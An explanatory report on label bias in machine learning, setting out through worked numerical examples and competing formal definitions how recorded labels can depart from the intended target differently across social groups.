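# Label bias: when the gap between recorded labels and the intended target differs between groups

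## Labels, constructs and groups

Label bias is a flaw in the data from which a machine-learning model learns. The recorded answers that the model learns to reproduce differ from what its builders want it to predict, and the pattern of the difference varies from one social group to another. A university, hospital or court that relies on such a model may disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and routine accuracy checks can miss the problem because they use the same recorded answers. (The phrase also names two unrelated things: a defect of some sequence models, which makes them favour states with few possible successors, and the tendency of language models to favour certain answer options whatever the question.)

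### Training and testing on the same labels

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with answers. Each example has features, which are the facts available when the prediction is made, such as an applicant's school marks or the words of an online post, and a label, which is the answer. Other disciplines' names for the label include dependent variable, response variable, outcome, annotation and rating (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025, *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*).

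A training algorithm searches for a function f that turns features into predictions close to the labels. For n examples with features xᵢ and recorded labels ỹᵢ, it tries to make this average as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ J(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ)

Here J, the loss function, penalizes each mismatch between prediction and label. The description fits both ordinary linear regression and large neural networks. The formula includes only the recorded labels. If those labels are wrong in a regular way that the features can predict, learning that pattern reduces the loss.

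Builders also need to know whether f works on new cases. As *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes, they usually train on one part of the dataset and hold back the other for a final test. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not against faulty labels, because both parts normally come from the same records.

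*A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, by Tay, Woo and colleagues, describes a model that infers personality from the Facebook posts of more than 60,000 users. Its labels were the users' own reports of their personality. Practitioners call such labels "ground truth", but Tay and colleagues warn against taking the term literally, because the labels can be as unreliable or invalid as any other data. If people describe their own character too favourably, a model that reproduces this bias will score better against the labels than one that infers their character accurately.

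Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out the same habit in *Ground(less) Truth*: researchers who compare human and algorithmic decisions typically judge both by their accuracy on whatever labels an existing dataset contains. A doctor or social worker is often assessing something broader than the label records, so researchers can mistake a difference in aims for human error.

### From construct to label

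Suppose a university wants to predict which applicants will succeed as students. Success is the construct of interest, written Y* ("Y-star"), which is what the model should predict, whether or not anyone has measured it. No single quantity captures it. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) uses this example and notes that the definition of success is open to dispute. The university therefore uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct, and course grades are the obvious candidate. It records a 1 for each past student whose first-year average cleared some cut-off and a 0 for everyone else. This entry is the observed label, written Ỹ ("Y-tilde").

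The observed label Ỹ can differ from the proxy as well as from the construct, for example when a clerk enters the wrong grade. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives a more consequential example. Income is a common proxy for socioeconomic status, and using it this way assumes both that income tracks status and that the records of income are accurate. According to a Human Rights Watch report cited in the paper, the second assumption failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which totalled a claimant's pay over a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits as a result.

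Some labels measure the target itself rather than a proxy, as when a ruler is used to measure height, though the reading may still be inaccurate.

The last element is the group, G, a social category such as sex, race or age band across which we compare the quality of the labels. In the university's case, G might separate students who came straight from school from those who enrolled later in life. Suppose the older students more often hold jobs, which lowers their first-year grades, but the same share of them go on to succeed. Among students who have what the university is looking for, a larger share of the older ones would then fall below the cut-off.

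### One hundred students

The table below describes 100 invented students, 60 school-leavers (group A) and 40 mature students (group B). It gives both Y* and Ỹ for every student, which real datasets almost never do. A model trained on the recorded labels has given each student a score of 0.8 or 0.2, its estimate of their chance of success.

| Group and score | Succeeds, label 1 | Succeeds, label 0 | Does not succeed, label 1 | Does not succeed, label 0 | Total |
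|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, score 0.8 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| A, score 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 22 | 30 |
| **A, all** | **27** | **3** | **3** | **27** | **60** |
| B, score 0.8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| B, score 0.2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 30 |
| **B, all** | **12** | **8** | **2** | **18** | **40** |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom Y* is positive, P(Y* = 1 | G = g). In this table it is 50% for both school-leavers (30 of 60) and mature students (20 of 40). In the recorded labels, 30 school-leavers (50%) but only 14 mature students (35%) count as successes, so the whole gap comes from the labelling. Groups can also have different base rates in reality, and such a difference is not a fault in the labels. Tay and colleagues stress this for psychological tests, where a measure may pick up a genuine difference between groups.

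The missed-positive rate, π0 = P(Ỹ = 0 | Y* = 1, G = g), is the share of a group's true positives that are labelled negative. It is 10% for the school-leavers (3 in 30) and 40% for the mature students (8 in 20). The false-positive label rate, π1 = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y* = 0, G = g), is the share of a group's true negatives that are labelled positive. It is 10% in both groups (3 in 30 and 2 in 20). The groups' label error rates therefore differ only among students who will succeed.

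The agreement rate, P(Ỹ = Y* | G = g), is the share of a group whose label is right, so it does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. It is 90% for school-leavers (54 of 60) and 75% for mature students (30 of 40).

These rates describe the labels, whereas equal calibration, which the fairness literature also calls sufficiency, describes a model's scores. It requires a given score to correspond to the same chance of a positive outcome in every group. In symbols, Y* is independent of G given the score f(X), where X stands for the features. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) notes that this is slightly weaker than perfect calibration within each group. A score of 0.8 that corresponded to a 70% chance in every group would satisfy sufficiency but not perfect calibration.

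The table's scores match the recorded labels in each group. Among students with a score of 0.8, 80% have a positive label, and among those with a score of 0.2, 20% do. Measured against Y*, however, the low score corresponds to a 20% chance of success for a school-leaver (6 of 30) and a 40% chance for a mature student (12 of 30). If the university turned away everyone with a low score, then of the students who would have succeeded, it would reject 6 of 30 school-leavers (20%) and 12 of 20 mature students (60%).

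Zhang and colleagues analyse the case in which label errors depend only on a person's true label and group. They prove that when the error rates differ between groups, a score that is equally calibrated across groups against the recorded labels will be unequally calibrated against the true ones, except in special cases where the differences cancel.

Accuracy misleads in the same way. If the model predicts success for everyone with a score of 0.8 and failure for everyone else, its predictions match the labels 80% of the time in each group, which looks fair, but they match Y* for 80% of school-leavers and only 65% of mature students. A model that predicted Y* perfectly would have a measured accuracy equal to the rate at which the labels agree with Y*, which is 90% for school-leavers and 75% for mature students. An auditor who had only the labels would probably conclude that the perfect model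 was the unfair one.

Research papers use the same symbols for different things. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), which concerns tools that predict reoffending, uses Y for the observed outcome (rearrest) and Y* for the true one (reoffence). Guerdan and colleagues also use Y for the observed proxy, but Zhang and colleagues use it for the true label. In *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) use π1 for missed positives and π0 for false positives, but they reverse the two in their 2025 paper. This report follows the 2025 usage.

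### Where the distinction comes from

The separation of a concept from its measurement is much older than machine learning. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, trace it through psychological testing, survey research, epidemiology and econometrics, which share a simple starting model. In the symbols used here it reads

Ỹᵢₜ = Y*ᵢ + εᵢₜ

where i is a person, t is the occasion of measurement and ε is the error. Someone who really watches three hours of television a day might report two hours in one interview and four in the next. If the errors are random in this sense, repetition helps, because the highs and lows cancel and the average closes in on the truth.

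Measurement errors need not be random. Jacobs and Wallach contrast height measured with a ruler, whose errors an analyst can often treat as random noise, with height as people report it on dating websites. A study by Toma and colleagues found that both men and women overstate their height there, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging any number of these reports would still overstate men's heights by more than women's, which is the basic pattern of label bias, even though no machine learning is involved.

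Psychologists who design tests call this pattern measurement bias. It occurs when people from different groups who have the same level of a trait tend to get different scores. Tay and colleagues explain that it can be hard to spot from averages, because a test may overrate one group at the low end of the scale and underrate it at the high end, leaving the group means equal.

Machine learning mostly did not use this framework. According to Chew and colleagues, the field commonly treats all disagreement among labelers as noise. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that practitioners are most familiar with checking whether a score predicts some external criterion, which is one of several kinds of evidence social scientists use to judge a measurement.

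Even research on algorithmic fairness has mostly treated recorded labels as correct. Li and colleagues divide most of the remedies proposed in this field by 2022 into two families. One constrains the model so that some measure of performance is equal across groups, and the other collects more training examples. Both usually assume, often implicitly, that the observed label is an unbiased gold standard. The measures of fairness depend on the same assumption. "Equalized odds", for example, requires a model to have the same error rates in every group, and in practice an error means a disagreement with Ỹ. Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model adjusted and evaluated in this way can produce reassuring test results while making the underlying bias worse.

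Suresh and Guttag use a hypothetical example of two engineers to show why the assumption matters. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates, trained on human assessments of their quality, and it seldom rates women as suitable. He also collects more data on women, but the model doesn't improve. He already had enough data on women, but the assessments were a poor proxy for candidates' actual qualifications, and further assessments from the same source had the same fault.

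One early exception was a 2009 proposal by Kamiran and Calders to alter a dataset's labels just enough to make positive labels equally common in every group. Li and colleagues object that this assumes equal base rates, which often don't hold. Some diseases are more common in some populations, for example, and hateful posts may target some groups more than others. In the table of students, whose true base rates are equal, the method would close the gap between the recorded success rates of 50% and 35%, but the labels it changed would not necessarily be the wrong ones. If a disease were truly twice as common in one group, the method would make some correct labels wrong.

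## The definition and the formulas that express it

Li and colleagues gave a verbal definition of label bias in 2022 and have kept it almost unchanged since, although the formula beside it has changed. Label bias, they wrote, is "a systematic mismatch between the construct of interest and the observed label" in which the relationship behind the mismatch is not the same in every group. By their 2022 formula, the labels Ỹ are biased with respect to Y* if there is some group g0 for which

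P(Y* = Ỹ | G = g0) ≠ P(Y* = Ỹ | G ≠ g0)

The left side is the agreement rate for group g0 (women, for example), and the right side is the rate for everyone else. Among the hundred invented students, the labels are right for 75% of mature students and 90% of school-leavers, so the labels are biased.

### What the words require

Labels can be biased only with respect to a stated construct, because label bias is a mismatch between the two. For example, income figures could record pay exactly and still be a biased measure of skill.

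"Systematic" means that the mismatch comes from the way the labels are produced and would recur in a fresh batch. The P in the formula is a probability under that process, not a count in one dataset. If the university repeated the exercise with thousands more students and the two agreement rates were equal, the gap among the first hundred would have been due to chance. Psychologists also require test bias to be replicable. In *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014) describe bias as a replicable difference in scores that comes from something other than the trait being tested.

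Systematic errors can still affect individuals at random. Li and colleagues built such a case from the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census that records whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. The researchers supposed that the real target was something else, such as the income people deserved for their skills. To simulate that target, they randomly picked women with a negative label and treated them as positive, until the proportion of women who were positive matched the proportion of men.

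Nothing about an individual woman determines whether her label is wrong, but with these rounded shares, about 33 in every 100 women are true positives and only 10 have a positive label. The missed-positive rate is about 70% for women and zero for men, and the agreement rates are 77% and 100%. Models trained on the recorded labels appeared more accurate for women than for men when tested on the same kind of label, but they were less accurate for women when tested against the simulated target, and this gap grew as the researchers acquired more labels.

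Finally, the mismatch has to differ across groups. If a clerk loses the same share of every group's good results, the university has poor labels but not label bias in this sense. Some papers use the term more broadly. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Islev, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) applies it to any proxy that diverges systematically from the outcome of interest, and *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses it for measurement error in the label generally.

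Under the verbal definition, the relationship underlying the mismatch must differ between groups. The 2022 formula expresses this relationship as the agreement rate, and that choice causes problems.

### Error rates in place of agreement

In 2023 Li and colleagues adopted a different formula, which reappears in the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues. Label bias now exists when two groups differ in their missed-positive rate, their false-positive label rate, or both:

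π0(g) ≠ π0(h) or π1(g) ≠ π1(h), for some pair of groups g and h

Here π0(g) is the missed-positive rate within group g, and the other terms are defined similarly. The 2025 paper credits this condition to the 2022 paper, but the formula in the 2022 paper is the one about agreement. The students' labels are biased under either formula.

Zhang and colleagues arrange the same information as a table, which they call a transition matrix. For group g, the entry in row i and column j is

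T^g(i, j) = P(Ỹ = j | Y* = i, G = g)

This is the chance that a member of the group whose true label is i has the recorded label j. They also form an overall matrix T by averaging the groups' matrices, each weighted by the group's share of the population, P(G = g). The labels are biased if at least one group's matrix differs from T. For the hundred students, 60% of whom are school-leavers, the matrices look like this:

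| Students | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| School-leavers who succeed | 90% | 10% |
| School-leavers who do not | 10% | 90% |
| Mature students who succeed | 60% | 40% |
| Mature students who do not | 10% | 90% |
| Overall matrix, those who succeed | 78% | 22% |
| Overall matrix, those who do not | 10% | 90% |

With two possible labels, the entries of a group's matrix are π0, π1, 1 − π0 and 1 − π1. Two groups therefore have different matrices exactly when they differ in π0 or π1.

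Whether there is label bias under this definition does not depend on how the groups are weighted in T, as long as the weights are positive and add up to one. If two groups have different matrices, T cannot equal both, so at least one group differs from T. If all groups share one matrix, T is that same matrix under any such weights, so no group differs from it.

The weights in the paper need a small correction. Zhang and colleagues equate their weighted average with P(Ỹ = j | Y* = i), the error table of the whole population, but that table requires weighting each row by P(G = g | Y* = i), the group's share of the people with that true label. These weights differ from the paper's when base rates differ between groups. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have base rates of 50% and 10% and missed-positive rates of 10% and 40%. Weighting the groups by population gives an overall missed-positive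 rate of 25%. Weighting them by their number of true positives gives 15%, or 90 missed out of 600. Neither figure equals either group's rate, so the labels are biased with either set of weights.

Weights do affect how far a group appears to be from the average. If school-leavers made up 95% of the students, the overall missed-positive rate would be 11.5%, which is 1.5 points above their own rate and 28.5 points below the mature students' rate. Comparing each group with the average is enough to detect the bias, but comparing the groups directly is a better way to measure its size.

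### How agreement depends on the error rates

A simple equation links the two kinds of formula. A label can be wrong because a true positive has a negative label or because a true negative has a positive one. Write b for a group's base rate. The first kind of error affects a share b × π0 of the group, and the second a share (1 − b) × π1. Everyone else has the right label, so

agreement rate = 1 − [b × π0 + (1 − b) × π1]

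For the mature students this gives 1 − [0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1] = 0.75, as in the original count. The agreement rate depends on the two error rates of the labels and on the group's true base rate. Different combinations of these three values can produce the same agreement rate in two groups, and a difference in base rates can produce different agreement rates even when the error rates are the same.

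Labels can agree with the target equally often in two groups even when the errors differ. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 people, 500 of whom are truly positive. In the first group, 100 of the truly positive people are labeled negative and every other label is right. In the second, 100 of the truly negative people are labeled positive and every other label is right. Agreement is 90% in both groups, so there is no label bias by the 2022 formula. There is label bias by the error-rate formula, because the missed-positive rate is 20% in the first group and 0% in the second, and the false-positive label rate is 0% in the first and 20% in the second.

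Now suppose that the labelling misses 20% of true positives in both groups and never produces a false positive, but the base rates are 50% and 10%. Among 1,000 people in the group with the higher base rate, 100 have a wrong label, so agreement is 90%. Among 1,000 people in the other group, 20 have a wrong label, so agreement is 98%. The labels now count as biased under the 2022 formula, but not under the error-rate formula or the transition matrix, because every entry in the matrix is the same in both groups.

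This second disagreement is no oddity of the numbers. When two groups g and h have the same π0 and the same π1, the equation for agreement reduces to

agreement in g − agreement in h = (b of h − b of g) × (π0 − π1)

The 2022 formula therefore indicates bias whenever base rates differ, unless the two error rates are equal to each other. There is little reason to expect this in most real labelling.

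The first disagreement can also arise in a dataset that was not built to produce it. To test a method for finding wrong labels, Li and colleagues (2023) invented a population of 10,000 in which the labels work against a minority and in favour of the majority. The missed-positive rate is 40% in the minority and 5% in the majority, while the false-positive label rates are 5% and 20%. If true positives made up 30% of each group, agreement would be 84.5% in both. The dataset would then count as unbiased under the 2022 formula, which also came from Li and colleagues, although they designed it as an example of label bias.

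Agreement can even be higher in the group with worse labels. Suppose the base rates are still 50% and 10% and there are still no false positives, but the missed-positive rate in the second group rises from 20% to 60%. Its agreement rate is still 94%, against 90% in the first group. An auditor who went by agreement would conclude that the second group has better labels, even though most of its true positives go unrecorded. The risk of this error is greatest for rare conditions, because a group with few true positives has high agreement almost regardless of how many of them the labels miss.

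| Case | Base rates | π0 | π1 | Agreement rates | Biased by 2022 formula? | Biased by error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hundred students | 50%, 50% | 10%, 40% | 10%, 10% | 90%, 75% | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite errors | 50%, 50% | 20%, 0% | 0%, 20% | 90%, 90% | No | Yes |
| Unequal base rates only | 50%, 10% | 20%, 20% | 0%, 0% | 90%, 98% | Yes | No |
| Rare positives, mostly missed | 50%, 10% | 20%, 60% | 0%, 0% | 90%, 94% | Yes, but the ranking is reversed | Yes |

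### Which formula fits the definition

The error-rate formula matches the verbal definition better. That definition requires the relationship underlying the mismatch to differ between groups, and this relationship is most naturally the way a recorded label comes from a true one. The rates π0 and π1 describe that relationship, whereas the base rate describes the people. When only the base rates differ, a true positive has the same 20% chance of a negative label in either group, and it would be odd to call that a difference in the labelling. Li and colleagues object to methods that treat every difference in base rates as a fault, but their 2022 formula comes close to doing so.

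The relationship between recorded labels and the intended target also includes the direction of the errors. If a positive label means "fit for the job" and the two groups have opposite errors, 100 qualified candidates in the first group are labeled unfit, and 100 unqualified candidates in the second are labeled fit. Li and colleagues (2022) distinguished between these kinds of error in their fairness goals. They aimed for an equal true positive rate for women and men in their income models, and an equal false positive rate for African American English and other tweets in their models that detect offensive tweets.

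The consequences for a trained model support the same conclusion. Suppose that errors depend only on a person's true label and group, and that a model's scores match the share of positive recorded labels in each group. In the case of opposite errors, 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 then have a positive recorded label in each group. In the first group, only truly positive people can have a positive recorded label, and 80% of them do, so the real share of positives at this score is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%. In the second group, all truly positive people have a positive recorded label, along with a fifth of the truly negative people. If p is the real share, then p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.6, which makes p 50%. As with the students, the same score corresponds to different real shares in the two groups, although the labels count as unbiased under the 2022 formula.

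This problem does not arise when only the base rates differ. A score of 0.4 then corresponds to a real share of 50% in both groups. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, under the same assumption about errors, scores that are equally calibrated against the recorded labels are also equally calibrated against the true ones if every group has the same invertible transition matrix.

Agreement rates still have some merit. The 2025 paper also describes label bias as a difference in the "quality" of labels, and one reasonable measure of quality is the agreement rate, the chance that a randomly chosen label is right. As in the student example, this is the accuracy that a perfect model would appear to have. The average harm per person can differ between groups too. In the case of unequal base rates, 100 people in every 1,000 wrongly have a negative label in one group and 20 in the other.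 These differences are real, but they arise when the same labeling flaw affects different populations.

Someone who has only the labels may instead want to know what share of people with a negative label are really positive. In the same example, it is 100 of 600 (17%) in the first group and 20 of 920 (2%) in the second. This share also depends on the base rate, so it too can differ between groups when the labelling does not. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025), which expresses assumptions about bias as short logic programs, uses both directions. For flawed features, it specifies the chance of each true value given the recorded value and the group, because the model may have to infer the true value from a flawed feature when it makes a prediction. For flawed labels, it specifies the chance of each recorded label given the true label and the group, as π0 and π1 do.

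### The general form

The error-rate formula is a special case of a condition that works for any kind of label. Label bias exists if, for some value y of the construct and some pair of groups g and h,

P(Ỹ | Y* = y, G = g) ≠ P(Ỹ | Y* = y, G = h)

where each side stands for the whole distribution of recorded labels. In words, Ỹ depends on G once Y* is given. This is the psychologists' measurement bias, stated for labels.

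Psychologists call the absence of such bias measurement invariance. Adolf and colleagues take the condition for it from a 1989 definition by Mellenbergh. Translated into the symbols used here, the definition requires that

f(Ỹ | Y* = y) = f(Ỹ | Y* = y, G = g)

for every y and every g, where f is a probability distribution. Any effect of the group on the label must then run through the construct itself. Adolf and colleagues illustrate this with a questionnaire on agreeableness. Two equally agreeable people should get the same score, apart from measurement error, even if one of them is keener to make a good impression. In this example the "group" is a personality tendency and not a social category, because Mellenbergh's definition places no restriction on the type of variable.

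Labels can also be free of bias when base rates differ between groups. In an example from *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models*, a reading test is unbiased between cohorts of pupils if the answers depend only on how well each pupil reads.

Leaving out the conditioning on Y* produces a different definition. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, count labels as biased if Ỹ depends on G, so that one group has a larger share of positive labels than another. They can do this because they assume that the true label is independent of the group. In their example of university admissions, intellectual potential has the same distribution in every social group, so any gap in the recorded grades must have another source. Under that assumption, any labels their condition counts as biased are also biased under the general form. If recorded labels depended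 only on the true label, and the true label had the same distribution in every group, the recorded labels would also have the same distribution in every group.

Their condition can miss bias. Suppose that half of each group is truly positive, that one group's labels are perfect, and that the other's have a 20% error rate in both directions. Then 50% of each group is labelled positive, because the second group's errors cancel out. The condition is also unreliable if the assumption is false. In the example with unequal base rates, the recorded shares are 40% and 8%, a large gap that unbiased labelling would also produce. Rateike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold for every choice of true label.

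Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, describe label bias more broadly, as leading to unequal label error rates or to a misrepresentation of "subgroup prevalence". If prevalence here means the share of positives, then recorded shares of 40% and 8% would qualify when the true shares are 50% and 10%, even though both groups have the same error rates. Almost any label error distorts a group's share of positives, so this definition would include much ordinary mislabelling.

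The general form also doesn't specify which group the bias harms. Adriaensen and colleagues do, describing biased labels as less favourable on average to the sensitive group than the true labels are. In one of their examples, a lender turns down 21% of the applicants from a poor neighbourhood who could repay, and random mistakes then reverse some decisions from every neighbourhood. If the mistakes reverse 5% of decisions, the missed-positive rate is about 24% in the poor neighbourhood (0.21 × 0.95 + 0.79 × 0.05) and 5% elsewhere, while the false-positive label rate is 5% everywhere. The bias in this example harms applicants from the poor neighbourhood, but labels can also be biased because they are too favourable to an already advantaged group. The model of label changes in *How to be fair?* (2024) allows for both kinds of bias.

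That paper describes label bias as different treatment based solely on a person's group. The general form also includes differences that arise in other ways. The university's mature students, for example, have lower grades because more of them have jobs, not because anyone marks them down for their age. Among students with the same job and the same Y*, the two groups might well have identical labels. The labels are still biased between the groups as a whole, because the condition holds only Y* fixed. Whether it should also hold other things fixed is partly a causal question, and *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* sets out causal conditions under which the gap appears.

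### Several groups and several labels

The 2022 formula has a binary G and compares one group with everyone else. With more than two groups, an auditor who checks only one of them can miss a difference. Suppose three equally large groups have agreement rates of 95%, 90% and 85%. If the auditor takes the middle group as g0, both sides of the formula equal 90%, because the other two groups average 90%. The bias appears only when the auditor tries one of the other groups. Comparing the groups in pairs avoids this problem, and it also works for error rates.

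The 2025 version by Li and colleagues allows any number of groups. They applied it to hate speech, grouping posts by the sexuality (four groups), race (three) or gender (two) of the people attacked. They also allow G to be an intersection of attributes, which can change whether labels count as biased. For example, if white women, Black women, white men and Black men have equal numbers of truly positive cases, and the labels miss 10%, 30%, 30% and 10% of them respectively, the missed-positive rate is 20% for each gender and each race. Only comparing all four groups reveals the bias. A finding that labels are unbiased therefore applies only to the groups compared.

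Equal error rates can hide unequal treatment within a group because each rate is an average over everyone in the group with a given true label. Some of those people may be much more likely than others to be mislabeled. The method that Li and colleagues propose for finding wrong labels assumes there is no such variation, which they name as a limitation, but the definition of label bias does not require this assumption.

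If the label can take more than two values, the transition matrix has more rows and columns. Adriaensen and colleagues likewise propose a separate probability, within each group, for every change from one label to another. With three labels, each group has six error rates instead of two, and label bias is a difference between groups in any of these rates.

The extra detail matters because two groups can have the same number of errors but different kinds of errors. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that doctors miss heart disease more often in women than in men and are more likely to give women a mental health diagnosis instead. Suppose that doctors missed it equally often in both sexes but recorded the women as having anxiety and the men as having indigestion. Labels reduced to "heart disease" and "no heart disease" would show no bias, but the full matrices would differ, and a model trained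 on the detailed labels could learn to send women to the wrong specialist.

### Labels on a continuous scale

Exact agreement becomes useless when labels are measurements or scores, as an experiment by Islev and colleagues makes clear. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each with a score from admissions officers on a scale of 4 to 20, and treated these scores as the truth. They then created biased labels:

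Ỹ = Y* + Z for men, and Ỹ = Y* − Z for women

Z is a random number drawn for each applicant from a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation 1. Here b is the size of the advantage to men, not a base rate. The researchers varied b from 0 to 2.5. At 2.5, a man and a woman with the same true score end up five points apart on average, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. When the researchers trained a model to predict these labels from a standard numerical summary of each application's text and admitted the top 20%, the share of women among those admitted fell to nearly zero.

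Z has zero probability of being exactly zero, so the agreement rate is 0% for both men and women, whatever the value of b. By the 2022 formula, even the most lopsided version of these labels is therefore unbiased. The labels still count as unbiased if a label is considered right when it falls within, say, one point of the truth. As in the earlier case of opposite errors, but now on a continuous scale, the men's errors are Z and the women's are −Z, so errors of any given size are equally common in both groups.

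The general form covers this case. Among applicants whose true score is 14, the men's labels centre on 14 + b and the women's on 14 − b, so the distributions differ whenever b is above zero. When b is zero, the distributions are identical and there is no label bias, even though almost every label is wrong.

A shift up or down is only one way for such distributions to differ. A common starting point in psychology is the linear model, which in the present notation reads

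Ỹ = τ + λY* + ε

where τ (tau) is a fixed shift, λ (lambda) is the number of points the label rises for each extra point of Y*, and ε is random error. According to Adolf and colleagues, if the shift, the slope and the spread of the errors are all the same in every group, the measurement is almost certainly free of bias between them. In the admissions experiment λ is 1 for everyone and the shift is b for men and −b for women.

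A difference in slope can produce the pattern that Tay and colleagues describe, in which the bias doesn't show in the averages. Suppose that one group's labels equal the true score, Y*, on average, and that the other's follow 7 + 0.5Y*. If both groups have an average true score of 14, their average labels are also 14. But in the second group, an applicant who deserves a 10 gets a 12, and one who deserves an 18 gets a 16, so the strongest applicants are underrated.

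Labels can also be shapes. In medical imaging, an expert may outline a tumour in a scan, and a model learns to draw the same outline. Two outlines almost never match exactly, so researchers measure their overlap with a score such as Dice, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, point out that a single overlap score does not show where or how the outlines are wrong. Suppose that a tumour covers 100 pixels. An outline that covers all of it plus 25 extra pixels has a Dice score of 200/225, or 0.89. An outline that lies wholly inside it and covers only 80 pixels has a score of 160/180, which is also 0.89. If experts drew the first kind for one group of patients and the second for another, the scores would match even though surgeons removed too much tissue from one group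 and too little from the other.

Parikh and colleagues therefore propose a signed measure: the number of excess pixels minus the number of missing pixels, divided by the combined area of the two outlines. This gives +0.2 and −0.2 in this example. In practice, they count the pixels against a model's confident predictions, because the true outlines are rarely available. A group average near zero can mean either that the outlines are good or that large errors in both directions cancel, so they also report the total disagreement.

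## How label bias differs from random label error

Under the error-rate definition, labels can be biased even if the mistakes within each group are random, because the error rates can still differ between groups. People often explain label bias as non-random error, in contrast to random noise, but this definition doesn't require errors to be non-random. Randomness and difference between groups are separate properties of label error, and they affect a model differently.

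### What an error can depend on

In the simplest case, the chance of error is the same for everyone, as when a clerk enters the wrong result on one form in ten, regardless of the student or the result. If the clerk records one pass in five as a fail but records every fail correctly, the chance of error depends on the true class (pass or fail). If the clerk makes this mistake more often for mature students than for school-leavers, the chance depends on both class and group. It can also depend on features of the individual case, such as how legible the handwriting is.

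*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives typical settings for two of these patterns. Crowd workers who label photographs tend to confuse classes that look alike, so their errors depend mainly on the true class. In diagnosis from medical images, errors depend more on the quality and difficulty of each image.

Terminology varies between papers. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls class-dependent errors "asymmetric" when a true label is more likely to be replaced by one particular wrong label than by others. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, divides label noise into three categories: noisy completely at random, noisy at random and noisy not at random. Errors that depend only on the true class count as "at random", even though they may all be in the same direction.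 Errors that depend on a feature count as "not at random". If the features include the group, every case of label bias is "not at random", even when chance decides which members of a group are mislabeled.

*Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) defines noise as "non-systematic errors" but then lists group-dependent error, which it links to discrimination, as one type of noise. Its formula for purely random noise also needs correcting, because it makes the recorded label independent of the true one, which would leave the labels useless. The constant in the formula should be the probability that the two labels differ.

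Epidemiologists use more fitting terms. They call errors in recording a disease non-differential if the error rates are the same in the groups they are comparing, such as smokers and non-smokers, and differential if the rates differ. Label bias is differential misclassification of the outcome, with social groups in place of smokers and non-smokers. Non-differential errors can still be large, and they can all be in the same direction.

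Non-differential error can shrink a gap in base rates between groups but, unlike label bias, cannot create or reverse one, as long as the error rates π0 and π1 add up to less than one. In a group with base rate b, the recorded share of positives is (1 − π0 − π1) × b + π1. If two groups have the same error rates, the recorded gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − π0 − π1. For example, with base rates of 50% and 10% and a 20% error rate in both directions, the recorded shares are 50% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from 40 to 24 percentage points.

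Differential error has no such limit. Among the hundred invented students, it created a 15-point gap where none existed. It can also hide a gap. If the true base rates are 50% and 40%, and the records miss a fifth of the positives in the first group only, both groups have a recorded rate of 40%.

### Direction and difference between groups

Errors have a direction if true positives and true negatives have different chances of getting the wrong label, so that π0 and π1 differ. Whether errors have a direction and whether they differ between groups are independent questions, as four versions of the university's records illustrate:

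| | Same in both groups | Different between groups |
|---|---|---|
| **No direction** | The clerk swaps pass and fail on 10% of all forms. | The clerk swaps pass and fail on 5% of school-leavers' forms and 25% of mature students' forms. |
| **Direction** | The clerk loses 20% of all passes. | The clerk loses 30% of mature students' passes and makes no other mistakes. |

Only the right-hand column contains label bias. Errors described as "systematic" do not always belong in that column, because researchers also use the word for errors that tend in a particular direction. For example, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* attributes class-dependent noise to "systematic confusion between classes", which may well be the same for every group.

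Random label errors don't necessarily cancel out, even when positives and negatives are equally likely to be mislabeled. If 100 of 1,000 people are truly positive and 20% of the labels in each class flip, 20 positives become negative and 180 negatives become positive. The recorded share of positives rises from 10% to 26% because there are many more negatives to flip.

### How errors move the cutoff

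Suppose that errors depend only on a person's true class and group, and let η (eta) be the true probability that someone with features x is positive. Such a person can get a positive label in two ways. They may be truly positive, with probability η, and get the right label, with probability 1 − π0. Or they may be truly negative, with probability 1 − η, and get the wrong label, with probability π1. Together this gives

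P(Ỹ = 1 | x) = (1 − π0)η + π1(1 − η) = (1 − π0 − π1)η + π1

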